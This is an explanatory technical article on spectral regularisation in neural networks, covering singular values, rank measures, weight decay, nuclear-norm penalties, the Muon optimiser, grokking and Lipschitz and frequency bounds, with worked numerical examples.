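# Spectral Regularisation and the Simplicity of the Functions Neural Networks Learn

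## Weight matrices, singular values and what "simple function" means

Spectral regularisation methods penalise or limit the singular values of a neural network's weight matrices during training. These values are the factors by which each matrix stretches its input. Some researchers use the methods to stop a network's output from changing sharply when its input changes slightly. Others use them to make the matrices easier to compress, or to keep the network from memorising wrong labels. These effects are often explained by saying that the methods steer training toward simpler functions. But "simple" has several meanings in this literature, and a method that makes a network simpler in one sense can make it more complex in another.

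### A network as a chain of matrices

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a rectangular table of adjustable numbers, and then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. One common choice, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, write a network with d matrices as

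ŷ = W_d ψ(W_{d−1} … ψ(W_1 x)),

where x is the input, ŷ the output and ψ the nonlinear function. (Most networks also add a constant to each entry, which the formula omits.) Without the nonlinear steps the matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not.

Training usually starts from random matrices. At each step, an algorithm measures the loss, which is the network's error on some training examples, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A number called the learning rate scales these adjustments. Regularisation also pushes the weights toward some desired property, usually making the network fit the training examples less closely.

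### Singular values and the three norms

The 2×2 matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two input directions are perpendicular and every other input is a mixture of them, so the factors 3 and 1 fully describe how much W stretches its inputs. These factors are the singular values of W. W turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of length 3 and 1.

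Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, which usually differ from the input directions. Its singular values are the factors by which it scales vectors along those input directions. A matrix with m rows and n columns has as many singular values as the smaller of m and n, and some may be zero. The weight spectrum is the list of a weight matrix's singular values from largest to smallest.

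Three measures of a matrix's size come from this list:

- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. No input grows by more than this factor.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √10, or about 3.16. Squaring and adding the four entries of W also gives 10, so a computer can find this norm without finding the singular values.
- The nuclear norm is the plain sum of the singular values, here 4.

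The nuclear norm can serve as a stand-in for the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. Rank changes only in whole steps, so an algorithm that makes small adjustments cannot reduce it gradually. The nuclear norm changes continuously and is convex, meaning that its graph has no separate valleys where a minimisation could get stuck. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) are among those who penalise it in place of rank, in *Spectral Weight Decay*.

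### Stable rank and effective rank

Exact rank also describes a trained matrix poorly, because the small singular values are seldom exactly zero. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny change to the entries can alter the rank. Researchers therefore use two continuous substitutes.

The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. For W it is 10/9, or about 1.11. Effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli's 2007 signal-processing paper, *The Effective Rank*. Its calculation starts by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, which for W gives the proportions 3/4 and 1/4. The entropy of these proportions, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly they spread and is about 0.56 for W. The effective rank is e^H, or about 1.75. Both measures lie between 1 and the true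 rank, and both reach the true rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

Stable rank and effective rank can differ widely on the same matrix. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of 1.99 and an effective rank of about 88. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both for this reason, describing stable rank as sensitive to the dominance of one leading direction and effective rank as sensitive to how many directions carry some weight in total. Andriianov and colleagues chose effective rank on practical grounds. When they cut a language model's matrices down to their effective ranks, the model kept its quality, but further cuts degraded it sharply. Stable rank gave no such threshold, because it can be close to one while many directions are still in use.

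Unfortunately "effective rank" is not one quantity in the literature. Huh and colleagues drop the exponential and give the name to the entropy itself. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, do the same and then divide by the rank, so as to compare layers of different sizes. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, keeps the exponential but squares the singular values first. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the squared proportions, again after squaring the singular values. Ipsen and Saibaba note that stable rank, too, goes by the name, and Yan, Zhang and Tan (2025), in *ER-LoRA*, call both an entropy-based measure and stable rank "effective ranks" within a single paper. The same small matrix W gets six different scores:

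| Quantity called "effective rank" | Where | Value for W |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy | Roy and Vetterli; Andriianov and colleagues | 1.75 |
| Exponential of the entropy, singular values squared first | Truong | 1.38 |
| Participation ratio | *Differential Functionalism* | 1.22 |
| Stable rank | usage noted by Ipsen and Saibaba | 1.11 |
| Entropy | Huh and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Entropy divided by rank | Yunis and colleagues | 0.28 |

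The measures in the second, third and fourth rows are closely related. *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) derives such measures from one formula with an adjustable parameter, and raising it gives the largest direction more influence. But values from different rows must be converted before they can be compared. An entropy of 2, for instance, corresponds to an effective rank of about 7.4 on Roy and Vetterli's scale. Papers also differ in which matrix they measure. Huh and colleagues mostly use a matrix of similarities between the network's internal responses to different inputs, rather than the weights. From here on, "effective rank" means the exponential of the entropy, as in the original definition.

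### Inductive bias and effective capacity

A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes training reach one of these settings rather than another. It can come from a penalty, the training algorithm or the network's architecture. Huh and colleagues isolate the effect of architecture by replacing one matrix with a product of several, with no nonlinear steps in between. If the intermediate layers are wide enough, the network can compute exactly the same functions as before, but in their experiments longer products had lower effective rank after training.

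A network's effective capacity is the range of labellings it can fit under a given training procedure. The number of parameters is a poor guide to it. Yunis and colleagues recall a well-known experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which even small networks memorised randomly assigned labels. Such networks still predict well on new data when trained on true labels, so the ability to memorise does not by itself determine what a network learns. A penalty might therefore lower effective capacity without removing any parameters, by preventing training from reaching the weights needed for memorising.

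### Four meanings of "simple"

In the most concrete sense, a function is simple if its output changes little when its input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For a single matrix, it equals the spectral norm.

A second meaning of "simple" is low rank or low effective rank, which means that a matrix has few active directions. This bears only indirectly on the whole function, because a network with nonlinear steps has no rank of its own. Huh and colleagues claim that deeper networks learn simpler embeddings, the internal representations just before the last layer, but do not claim that the functions are simpler.

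In the third meaning, a function is simple if it is made up mostly of low-frequency waves. A function, like a sound, is a sum of waves. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reviews work on low rank and low frequency, as well as work in which "simple" means that a straight line or flat plane separates the classes. It groups all of this work under "simplicity bias", the tendency of training to find simple functions.

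Finally, a function can be simple because it has a short description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work with this meaning. They imagine sending someone the labels of a data set in as few bits as possible, by first describing a predictive model and then correcting its mistakes. The total cost of a model p is

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model and the sum runs over the training examples, charging more for each label y to which the model gave a low probability. The shortest possible description of the model has a name, Kolmogorov complexity, but no general procedure can compute it, so researchers rely on approximations. One of these is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how well a string of outputs compresses by looking for repeated patterns.

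These meanings can rank matrices differently, even 2×2 ones. Let A have rows (1000, 0) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates every vector by 90 degrees. A is simpler by the count of directions, because it has rank one, the lowest a nonzero matrix can have. But its spectral norm is 1,000, so moving the input by 0.01 in the first direction moves the output by 10. B has full rank, and its stable rank and effective rank are both 2, the maximum. But it is simpler by response to change. Its spectral norm is only 1, so it never enlarges a change in the input.

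B is simpler by the nuclear norm, at 2 against 1,000, even though the nuclear norm is usually used as a proxy for rank. This is because multiplying a matrix by a number larger than one increases all three norms but leaves its rank, stable rank and effective rank unchanged. A norm penalty therefore always acts on size, whatever else it does. The two kinds of simplicity also do not always improve together. Capping the singular values of the earlier matrix W at 1 lowers its spectral norm from 3 to 1 but raises its stable rank from 1.11 to 2.

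Description length is another measure of simplicity, and a function with a short description isn't always smooth. The function sin(1000x) takes a few characters to write down, but it oscillates fast and its slope reaches 1,000. A smooth curve made of fifty slow waves with arbitrary heights takes far longer to specify.

A simpler function is not always better. Marty and colleagues discuss telling water birds from land birds in photographs. The background often indicates the type of bird and is easier to use than the bird's shape, so a bias toward simplicity can produce a network that fails on a water bird standing in a field. In their account, the background model's shorter description favours it when there are few examples, but with more examples the bird-shape model's better predictions outweigh its longer description. They also describe the opposite case, where a preference for short descriptions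 protects a network from learning complicated cues that hold only in its training data.

### Two other subjects with similar names

"Spectral regularisation" has a different meaning in the older field of inverse problems, where the task is to recover a cause from noisy measurements, such as a sharp picture from a blurred one. The solution involves inverting a matrix. The inverse greatly stretches any direction that the matrix shrinks almost to nothing, which amplifies the noise. A spectral filter damps these directions. Tikhonov regularisation, the best-known filter, replaces the growth factor 1/s with 1/(s + c), where s is the factor by which the matrix shrinks a direction and c is a positive constant. The matrix in these problems comes from the data or the measuring process and stays fixed, whereas training changes the matrix in a neural network.

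"Spectral bias" is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slow variations of a target function before the fast ones. "Spectral" here refers to the function's Fourier spectrum, which is how much of each frequency it contains, and the definition does not involve singular values. Some theorems show that the singular values of the weight matrices limit the high frequencies in the network's function, but a network can show spectral bias without any penalty on its weights.

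### Weight decay, grokking and modular addition

Weight decay, the standard regulariser in deep learning, shrinks all weights by the same small proportion at each step. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) writes it as W ← W(1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. If ηλ is 0.01, singular values of 3 and 1 become 2.97 and 0.99. Their ratio does not change, so the shrinking step alone leaves both stable rank and effective rank unchanged. Yet Yunis and colleagues find that networks trained with weight decay end up with lower effective rank, which must come from the interaction between the shrinking and the gradient updates from the loss.

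Grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, is when a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In between, it seems only to have memorised the training examples, because its accuracy is perfect on those and poor on the rest.

The usual test task is modular addition, in which a network is given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. For 60 and 50, the sum is 110 and the answer is 13. Since a + b equals b + a, there are 4,753 distinct pairs, few enough to list in full. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes an experiment that trains on 2,376 of them and holds out the other 2,377. A network can fit the training pairs by memorising them or by finding the rule, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs shows which it has done.

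Weight decay shortened the delay in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026). All the runs with weight decay on this task generalised within 6,000 steps, while networks trained without it overfitted for a long time and then generalised slowly.

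## What each spectral penalty does to a weight matrix

Each spectral regularisation method applies a different rule to a matrix's singular values. A 4×4 weight matrix W with singular values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 is enough to show the differences. W has a stable rank of 1.27 and an effective rank of 2.52.

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, one for each nonzero singular value:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

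This sum is the singular value decomposition of W. Here vᵢ is an input direction, and W sends it to the output direction uᵢ. The matrix uᵢvᵢᵀ maps vᵢ to uᵢ and every input perpendicular to vᵢ to zero. The methods below change the numbers σᵢ but not the directions.

A penalty is an extra term in the loss. Each training step moves the weights against its gradient, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η times the penalty strength λ. The example uses ηλ = 0.1 and leaves out the gradient of the ordinary loss. Real steps are far smaller, but training repeats them thousands of times.

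### Weight decay and the spectral norm penalty

Weight decay corresponds to the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖²_F, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The penalty's gradient is λW, so one step multiplies W by 1 − ηλ. The example's singular values become 3.6, 1.8, 0.45 and 0.09, and the stable rank stays at 1.27.

The penalty and the shrinking step are equivalent only under plain gradient descent. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. This would distort the penalty's gradient, so AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step called decoupled weight decay.

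*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) penalises only the largest singular value, using the penalty (λ/2)σ₁². Small changes to the other singular values do not affect this penalty, so its gradient contains only the first term of the sum, λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. One step reduces the largest singular value from 4 to 3.6 and leaves the others at 2, 0.5 and 0.1. The stable rank rises to 1.33 because the largest value is now closer to the rest.

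They left the smaller values unpenalised because weight decay shrinks a layer's input in all directions, which may lose information about it. But the direction their penalty acts on can change. In the example, if nothing else changed the weights, the seventh step would reduce the largest value to 1.91. The value of 2 would then be the largest, and the penalty would start to act on it. Over many steps, the penalty brings the largest values closer together.

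### Normalisation, capping and orthogonality

Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, so the example's singular values become 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.025. The spectral norm is now 1, but the stable rank is still 1.27 because every value has shrunk by the same factor. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues wanted a method that reduces only the values that are too large (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025).

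Capping replaces every singular value above a limit τ with τ. With a limit of 1, singular values of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the stable rank rises to 2.26. *MuCon* (2026), which caps an optimiser's updates instead of the weights, gives a reason to prefer capping: of all matrices with spectral norm at most τ, the capped matrix is the closest to the original in Frobenius norm. In this example, capping moves the matrix by √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, whereas spectral normalisation moves it by 3.38 to reach the same spectral norm.

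Newhouse and colleagues also tested the "spectral hammer", a method that needs less computation because it sets only the largest singular value to the limit. In the example, it would reduce the singular value 4 to 1 but leave 2 unchanged, so the spectral norm would still be twice the limit. Applying the hammer after every update does not guarantee that the norm stays within the limit, because one update can raise several singular values at once.

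Orthogonality penalties push every singular value toward 1, so they raise small values as well as lowering large ones. A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 preserves the length of every input. One such penalty is (λ/4)‖WᵀW − I‖²_F, where I is the identity matrix. Each singular value contributes (λ/4)(σ² − 1)² to it, so a gradient step gives

σ ← σ − ηλ(σ³ − σ) = (1 + ηλ)σ − ηλσ³.

The cubic term makes this step unstable for large values. With ηλ = 0.1, it would change a singular value of 4 to −2, which means a singular value of 2 with its output direction reversed. With ηλ = 0.01, the example's values become 3.40, 1.94, 0.504 and 0.101, and the stable rank rises to 1.35. Repeating this smaller step eventually brings all four values to 1 and the stable rank to 4. Newhouse and colleagues report the objection, made by the inventors of spectral normalisation, that pushing all the values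 toward 1 limits the information a spectrum can hold.

### The nuclear norm penalty and soft-thresholding

The nuclear norm penalty is λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). Reducing a singular value by a given amount lowers this sum equally whether the value is large or small. The gradient is therefore λ times the polar factor, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and a step subtracts ηλ from every singular value. The singular values in the example become 3.9, 1.9, 0.4 and 0. The largest has lost 2.5 per cent, the third 20 per cent, and the smallest is now zero. The rank drops from 4 to 3 and the stable rank falls to 1.25.

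Subtraction needs some care when a singular value is smaller than the amount to be subtracted. The exact method starts from Z, the matrix after the ordinary loss step, and finds the matrix X that minimises

‖X‖_* + ‖X − Z‖²_F / (2τ),

where ‖X‖_* is the nuclear norm and τ = ηλ. This problem splits into one small problem for each singular value σ of Z, which is to minimise x + (x − σ)²/(2τ) over x ≥ 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = σ − τ. If that is negative, the minimum is at x = 0. The result is soft-thresholding:

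σ ← max(σ − τ, 0).

Andriianov and colleagues use an approximation that subtracts τ times the polar factor. With an exact polar factor, it matches soft-thresholding for singular values of at least τ but pushes smaller values past zero. With τ = 0.3, soft-thresholding turns the example into 3.7, 1.7, 0.2 and 0, while the approximation turns the last value into −0.2, which is a singular value of 0.2 with a reversed direction, twice the original 0.1. The next step brings it back to 0.1, so small values stay near zero without disappearing.

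This seems to do little harm. Andriianov and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model with each version. The effective rank changed in almost the same way in both runs, and the exact version ended with a higher loss on held-out text.

They also compared computing the polar factor before the ordinary loss step with computing it after. When the smallest singular value is close to zero, a tiny change to the weights can flip the sign of the polar factor along the corresponding singular direction, so the two orders can give results that differ by 2τ in spectral norm. The difference for weight decay is much smaller. They recommend computing the polar factor after the loss step. This recovered low-rank matrices slightly better in synthetic tests, but made little difference to language-model training at small learning rates.

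### One name for opposite effects

| Method | Singular values after one step | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.27 | 2.52 |
| Weight decay | 3.6, 1.8, 0.45, 0.09 | 1.27 | 2.52 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 3.6, 2, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.33 | 2.59 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.125, 0.025 | 1.27 | 2.52 |
| Capping at 1 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.26 | 3.25 |
| Orthogonality penalty (ηλ = 0.01) | 3.40, 1.94, 0.504, 0.101 | 1.35 | 2.62 |
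| Nuclear norm penalty | 3.9, 1.9, 0.4, 0 | 1.25 | 2.30 |

Only the nuclear norm penalty lowers the two rank measures, which both depend on the ratios between singular values. It subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so the smaller ones shrink relative to the largest. Shrinking only the largest value makes the others larger relative to it.

Newhouse and colleagues use "spectral weight decay" for the penalty on the largest singular value, while Andriianov and colleagues use it for the nuclear norm penalty. Both penalties reduce the spectral norm, but the first makes the spectrum more even and the second makes it less even, so an experiment showing that one helps is not evidence for the other.

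### Power iteration and Newton–Schulz iteration

Computing a full singular value decomposition at every training step would be too slow. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Polar Express* that the standard algorithms for it also make poor use of graphics processors, which are best at multiplying matrices. Most of these methods therefore rely on one of two iterations that use only matrix multiplications.

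Power iteration finds the largest singular value and its directions. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the part along v₁ soon dominates. If the vector in the example starts with equal parts along all four directions, W stretches it by a factor of 2.25 at first, 3.91 after one round and 3.99 after two, close to the true value of 4. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are nearly equal.

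Yoshida and Miyato run only one round per training step, starting from the previous step's vector. That vector is still nearly right because the weights have barely changed, and one round was accurate enough in their experiments.

Newton–Schulz iteration finds the polar factor. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, which brings every singular value to 1 or below, and then repeats

X ← (3/2)X − (1/2)XXᵀX.

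The product XXᵀX has the same singular vectors as X, but its singular values are cubed. Each round therefore replaces every singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³, without computing the singular values themselves. A singular value of 1 stays at 1, and smaller positive values rise toward it.

In the example, the first division gives 0.89, 0.44, 0.11 and 0.02. Five rounds turn these into 1.00, 1.00, 0.71 and 0.17. The cubic term is negligible for small values, so each round multiplies them by only about 1.5 and they rise slowly.

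The optimiser Muon normally uses a faster polynomial, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which more than triples small values in each round. Five rounds turn the example into 0.71, 1.12, 0.75 and 0.75. These are all near 1, but more rounds would not bring them to exactly 1. Amsel and colleagues put the remaining error at about 0.3. *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026) explains that the coefficients were deliberately chosen for speed, even though the values only end up in a band around 1.

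Andriianov and colleagues also use this polynomial for their nuclear norm step, so they subtract only roughly the same amount from each singular value. With ηλ = 0.1, the singular values in the example become 3.93, 1.89, 0.425 and 0.025, so the smallest stays above zero.

The polar factor can also be used to cap singular values. The smaller of a number x and a limit β is ½(β + x − |β − x|), and the absolute value of a number is the number times its sign. The polar factor acts as the sign of a matrix, so Newhouse and colleagues could turn this identity into a formula that caps all singular values at once. If the polar factor is approximate, small errors can build up late in training, when the learning rate is close to zero.

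### How Muon works

Muon applies the polar factor to the updates instead of the weights. Its name stands for "momentum orthogonalised by Newton–Schulz". Momentum is a running average of recent gradients G, and Muon's two steps are

M ← βM + (1 − β)G,

W ← W − η polar(M),

where β, usually between 0.9 and 0.95, sets how slowly the average forgets old gradients.

Suppose the momentum matrix M has the example's singular values. Plain gradient descent with momentum subtracts a multiple of M, so it changes the weights 40 times as much along the first singular direction as along the fourth. Muon changes them by the same amount along all four.

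If M is a good estimate of the gradient, a small change D to the weights changes the loss by approximately ⟨M, D⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Among all changes with a spectral norm of at most 1, −polar(M) lowers the loss most, which is the reason for choosing it. It lowers the loss by the nuclear norm of M, which is 6.6 in the example. A step along −M, scaled to the same spectral norm, would lower the loss by only 5.07.

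Muon alone does not penalise the weights, so they can keep growing. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) reports that without weight decay, the weights' spectral norms drift upward during training. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) saw weights and layer outputs in larger models grow past the range that their 16-bit number format represents precisely, and added weight decay to stop this.

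### The 1/λ limit

Combining Muon with weight decay limits the spectral norm of the weights. Let w be the spectral norm before a step. Decay reduces it to w(1 − λη). The Muon update has spectral norm η, so adding it can raise the result by at most η. The largest norm that can sustain itself satisfies

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which gives w = 1/λ.

A spectral norm that starts above the limit falls towards it quickly. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides shows that the excess over the limit is multiplied by at most 1 − λη at each step. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the limit is 2 and the factor is 0.95. A spectral norm of 4 falls to at most 3.9 after one step and to at most about 2.01 after a hundred. Once the norm is below 2, it stays there.

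This argument does not depend on the loss. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove a stronger result under assumptions that include a smooth loss and a suitably decreasing learning rate. They show that Muon with weight decay converges to a point satisfying the standard first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ, and they describe this as a form of spectral regularisation.

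The limit applies only to the largest singular value and may often have no effect. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which the example's spectrum already satisfies. Muon with weight decay also doesn't favour low rank. Andriianov and colleagues found that it produced higher effective ranks than most of the other optimisers they compared.

The limit also depends on the implementation. If the updates have spectral norm bη instead of η, the same balance gives a limit of b/λ. Muon's usual polynomial can produce values of up to about 1.2, which raises the limit to 1.2/λ. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this by using a polynomial that never exceeds 1.

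Liu and colleagues change the limit much more by multiplying each update by 0.2√max(A, B), where A and B are the numbers of rows and columns. This makes the update's typical entry match AdamW's in size. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix with λ = 0.1, it raises the limit from 10 to 128. PyTorch offers three scalings of Muon's updates, so the same λ can give three different limits.

AdamW has no comparable guarantee, because the learning rate does not control the spectral norm of its updates. Newhouse and colleagues also use Muon's known update size to set a softer cap, which replaces each singular value x with x − αx³ and then each result y with y + αy³. Suppose the limit is 1 and η = 0.1, so an update could raise a singular value from 1 to 1.1. Setting α to 0.159 brings 1.1 back to 1, while 0.5 becomes 0.498 and 0.1 hardly changes. They prove that a suitable α always exists if the matrix starts within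 the limit.

### Scale-invariant layers

A layer is scale-invariant if multiplying its weight matrix by a positive number leaves its output unchanged. Such layers are common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer uses its query and key matrices to compute how relevant parts of a text are to one another. Many transformers rescale the vectors these matrices produce to a fixed size, which cancels any change in the scale of either matrix.

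*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* argues that weight decay cannot directly simplify what scale-invariant layers compute. A weight matrix W equals ρΘ, where ρ is its Frobenius norm and Θ has norm 1. The layer's function depends only on Θ, which is the direction of W when its entries are treated as one long vector. Weight decay multiplies W by a number, so it changes ρ but not Θ. In the example, dividing W by its norm gives singular values of 0.889, 0.444, 0.111 and 0.022, both before and after a weight decay step.

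A nuclear norm step also changes the direction of W. After the step, the same division gives 0.895, 0.436, 0.092 and 0, so the layer computes a different function. The direction stays the same only if the nonzero singular values of W are all equal, because the polar factor is then a multiple of W.

The difference between weight decay and the nuclear norm step should matter most after a network has fitted its training examples, when the gradient of the loss is almost zero. According to the paper, weight decay then only scales the matrix down, while the nuclear norm step keeps removing small singular values. The paper proposes that this is why its networks grokked modular addition sooner with the nuclear norm step.

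The argument applies only to matrices whose scale the network cancels. Shrinking other matrices in the same transformer changes the function directly.

The paper acknowledges that weight decay still affects a scale-invariant layer indirectly, through the effective learning rate. Halving W leaves the loss unchanged but doubles its gradient, because a given change to the weights is twice as large relative to W. A gradient descent step is then twice as long and acts on a matrix half the size, so it turns the direction Θ about four times as far. Under Muon, whose step length does not depend on the size of the gradient, halving W doubles the turn.

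This weakens the claim about the period after memorisation. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. That probability never quite reaches 1, so the gradient becomes tiny but, apart from rounding, never reaches zero. As weight decay shrinks the matrix, the remaining gradient changes its direction faster and faster. Weight decay can therefore still change which function the layer ends up computing, but only by amplifying changes that come from the loss.

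## Theorems linking weight spectra to smoothness and capacity

Limiting the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Other theorems use the weight spectrum to bound the high-frequency content of the network's function or its error rate on new data. These results are the main mathematical case for spectral penalties. They all give upper bounds, some of which are far above the true values.

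### The product of spectral norms

Take a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L whose spectral norms are s₁, …, s_L, and feed it two inputs x and y. The first matrix stretches no vector by more than s₁, so

‖W₁x − W₁y‖ = ‖W₁(x − y)‖ ≤ s₁‖x − y‖.

Any constants that the layer adds cancel in the subtraction. ReLU cannot move the two results further apart, because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b| for any numbers a and b. The same argument applies to each later layer, which gives

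‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ s₁s₂⋯s_L ‖x − y‖.

The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the small changes this formula needs for other architectures. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, can contribute a factor of about 1.13 per layer. A residual block adds its input to the output of the layers inside it, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus theirs. Even if those layers have a constant of 1, the bound for the block is 2, and the bound for a stack of 24 such blocks is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

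The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Let diag(a, b) be the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Suppose a two-layer linear network applies diag(10, 0.1) and then diag(0.1, 10). Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product is 100. But the first coordinate grows tenfold and then shrinks tenfold, and the second does the reverse, so the output equals the input and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

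For a linear network, the product of the spectral norms equals the Lipschitz constant only if each matrix maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. ReLU adds a second source of error, since it can set the most stretched coordinates to zero. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that calculating the true constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

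### Why self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The product bound does not cover self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. The transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by a vector. For each token, it computes scores by taking the dot product of that token's query vector with every token's key vector. It exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, then uses them as weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

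Kim and colleagues proved that this step has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their argument already works when each token is a single number and the query, key and value matrices are all equal to 1. Let the tokens be x, c and −c. The output for the first token is

(x·e^{x²} + c·e^{cx} − c·e^{−cx}) / (e^{x²} + e^{cx} + e^{−cx}).

At x = 0, all three scores are zero, the attention weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. In general, the slope contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Capping the weight matrices at 1 would not limit the slope, because they are already equal to 1.

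One remedy is to keep the inputs within a fixed range, which makes the constant finite but dependent on that range. The best general bound of this type that Luo and colleagues list grows with the square of the range and the square root of the number of tokens.

Another is to change how the layer computes its scores. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key, and used the same matrix for both. A distant token then gets an exponentially small weight, so it can no longer change the output much. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and their bound on it grows as √N log N for N tokens.

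A more recent design, from *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026), limits the step size η instead. Its attention layer maps a query x to x minus η times a weighted average of the vectors Ay, where y runs over the tokens and the matrix A also determines the scores. The derivative of this map is I − ηH, where H is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the attention weights. If R is the length of the longest Ay, the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and R². When η is at most 2/R², the eigenvalues of I − ηH therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never moves two queries further apart.

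This design still needs inputs from a bounded set, and the limit of 1 applies only to changes in the query. The constant for changes in the other tokens is finite but may be larger. Furuya and colleagues prove that networks built from such layers can approximate, as closely as desired, any single-output function on the bounded set that obeys the same kinds of limit.

### Weight norms and high frequencies

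A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which means its input space divides into regions and its output is linear within each one. With one input and one output, the graph consists of straight segments joined at kinks. This case is enough to show why a function needs steep slopes or many kinks to contain strong high frequencies.

Suppose the graph has P segments and no slope larger than K in size. The second derivative is zero except at the P − 1 kinks, where the slope jumps by at most 2K. Taking the second derivative multiplies the Fourier transform f̃(ω) by −ω², so at any frequency ω other than zero

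|f̃(ω)| ≤ 2K(P − 1)/ω².

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, proved the general version, for ReLU networks of any width and depth with d inputs and one output. As the frequency ω grows, the network's Fourier transform shrinks as 1/ω^(d+1) in almost all directions, but it may shrink only as 1/ω² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between the network's linear regions. The factors multiplying these powers are at most the number of regions times the Lipschitz constant, which is itself at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. Since a ReLU network's output can keep growing far from the origin, its Fourier transform may exist only in a generalised sense, defined through its effect on smooth, rapidly decaying test functions.

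The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and shrinking the weights does not necessarily reduce it. This limits what a norm penalty can achieve here.

The theorem also limits only the absolute size of the high frequencies. Halving the last weight matrix halves the bound, but it halves the low frequencies too, so the ratio of high to low frequencies stays the same. If the network is a classifier without bias terms, every label stays the same. A smaller product of norms therefore doesn't make a function simple in the sense of consisting mostly of low frequencies.

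Rahaman and colleagues also looked for the predicted link during training. They fitted a six-layer network to a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes, and the spectral norms of its layers rose as it fitted the higher frequencies. They argue that the network learns high frequencies later because gradient descent can increase the weights only gradually.

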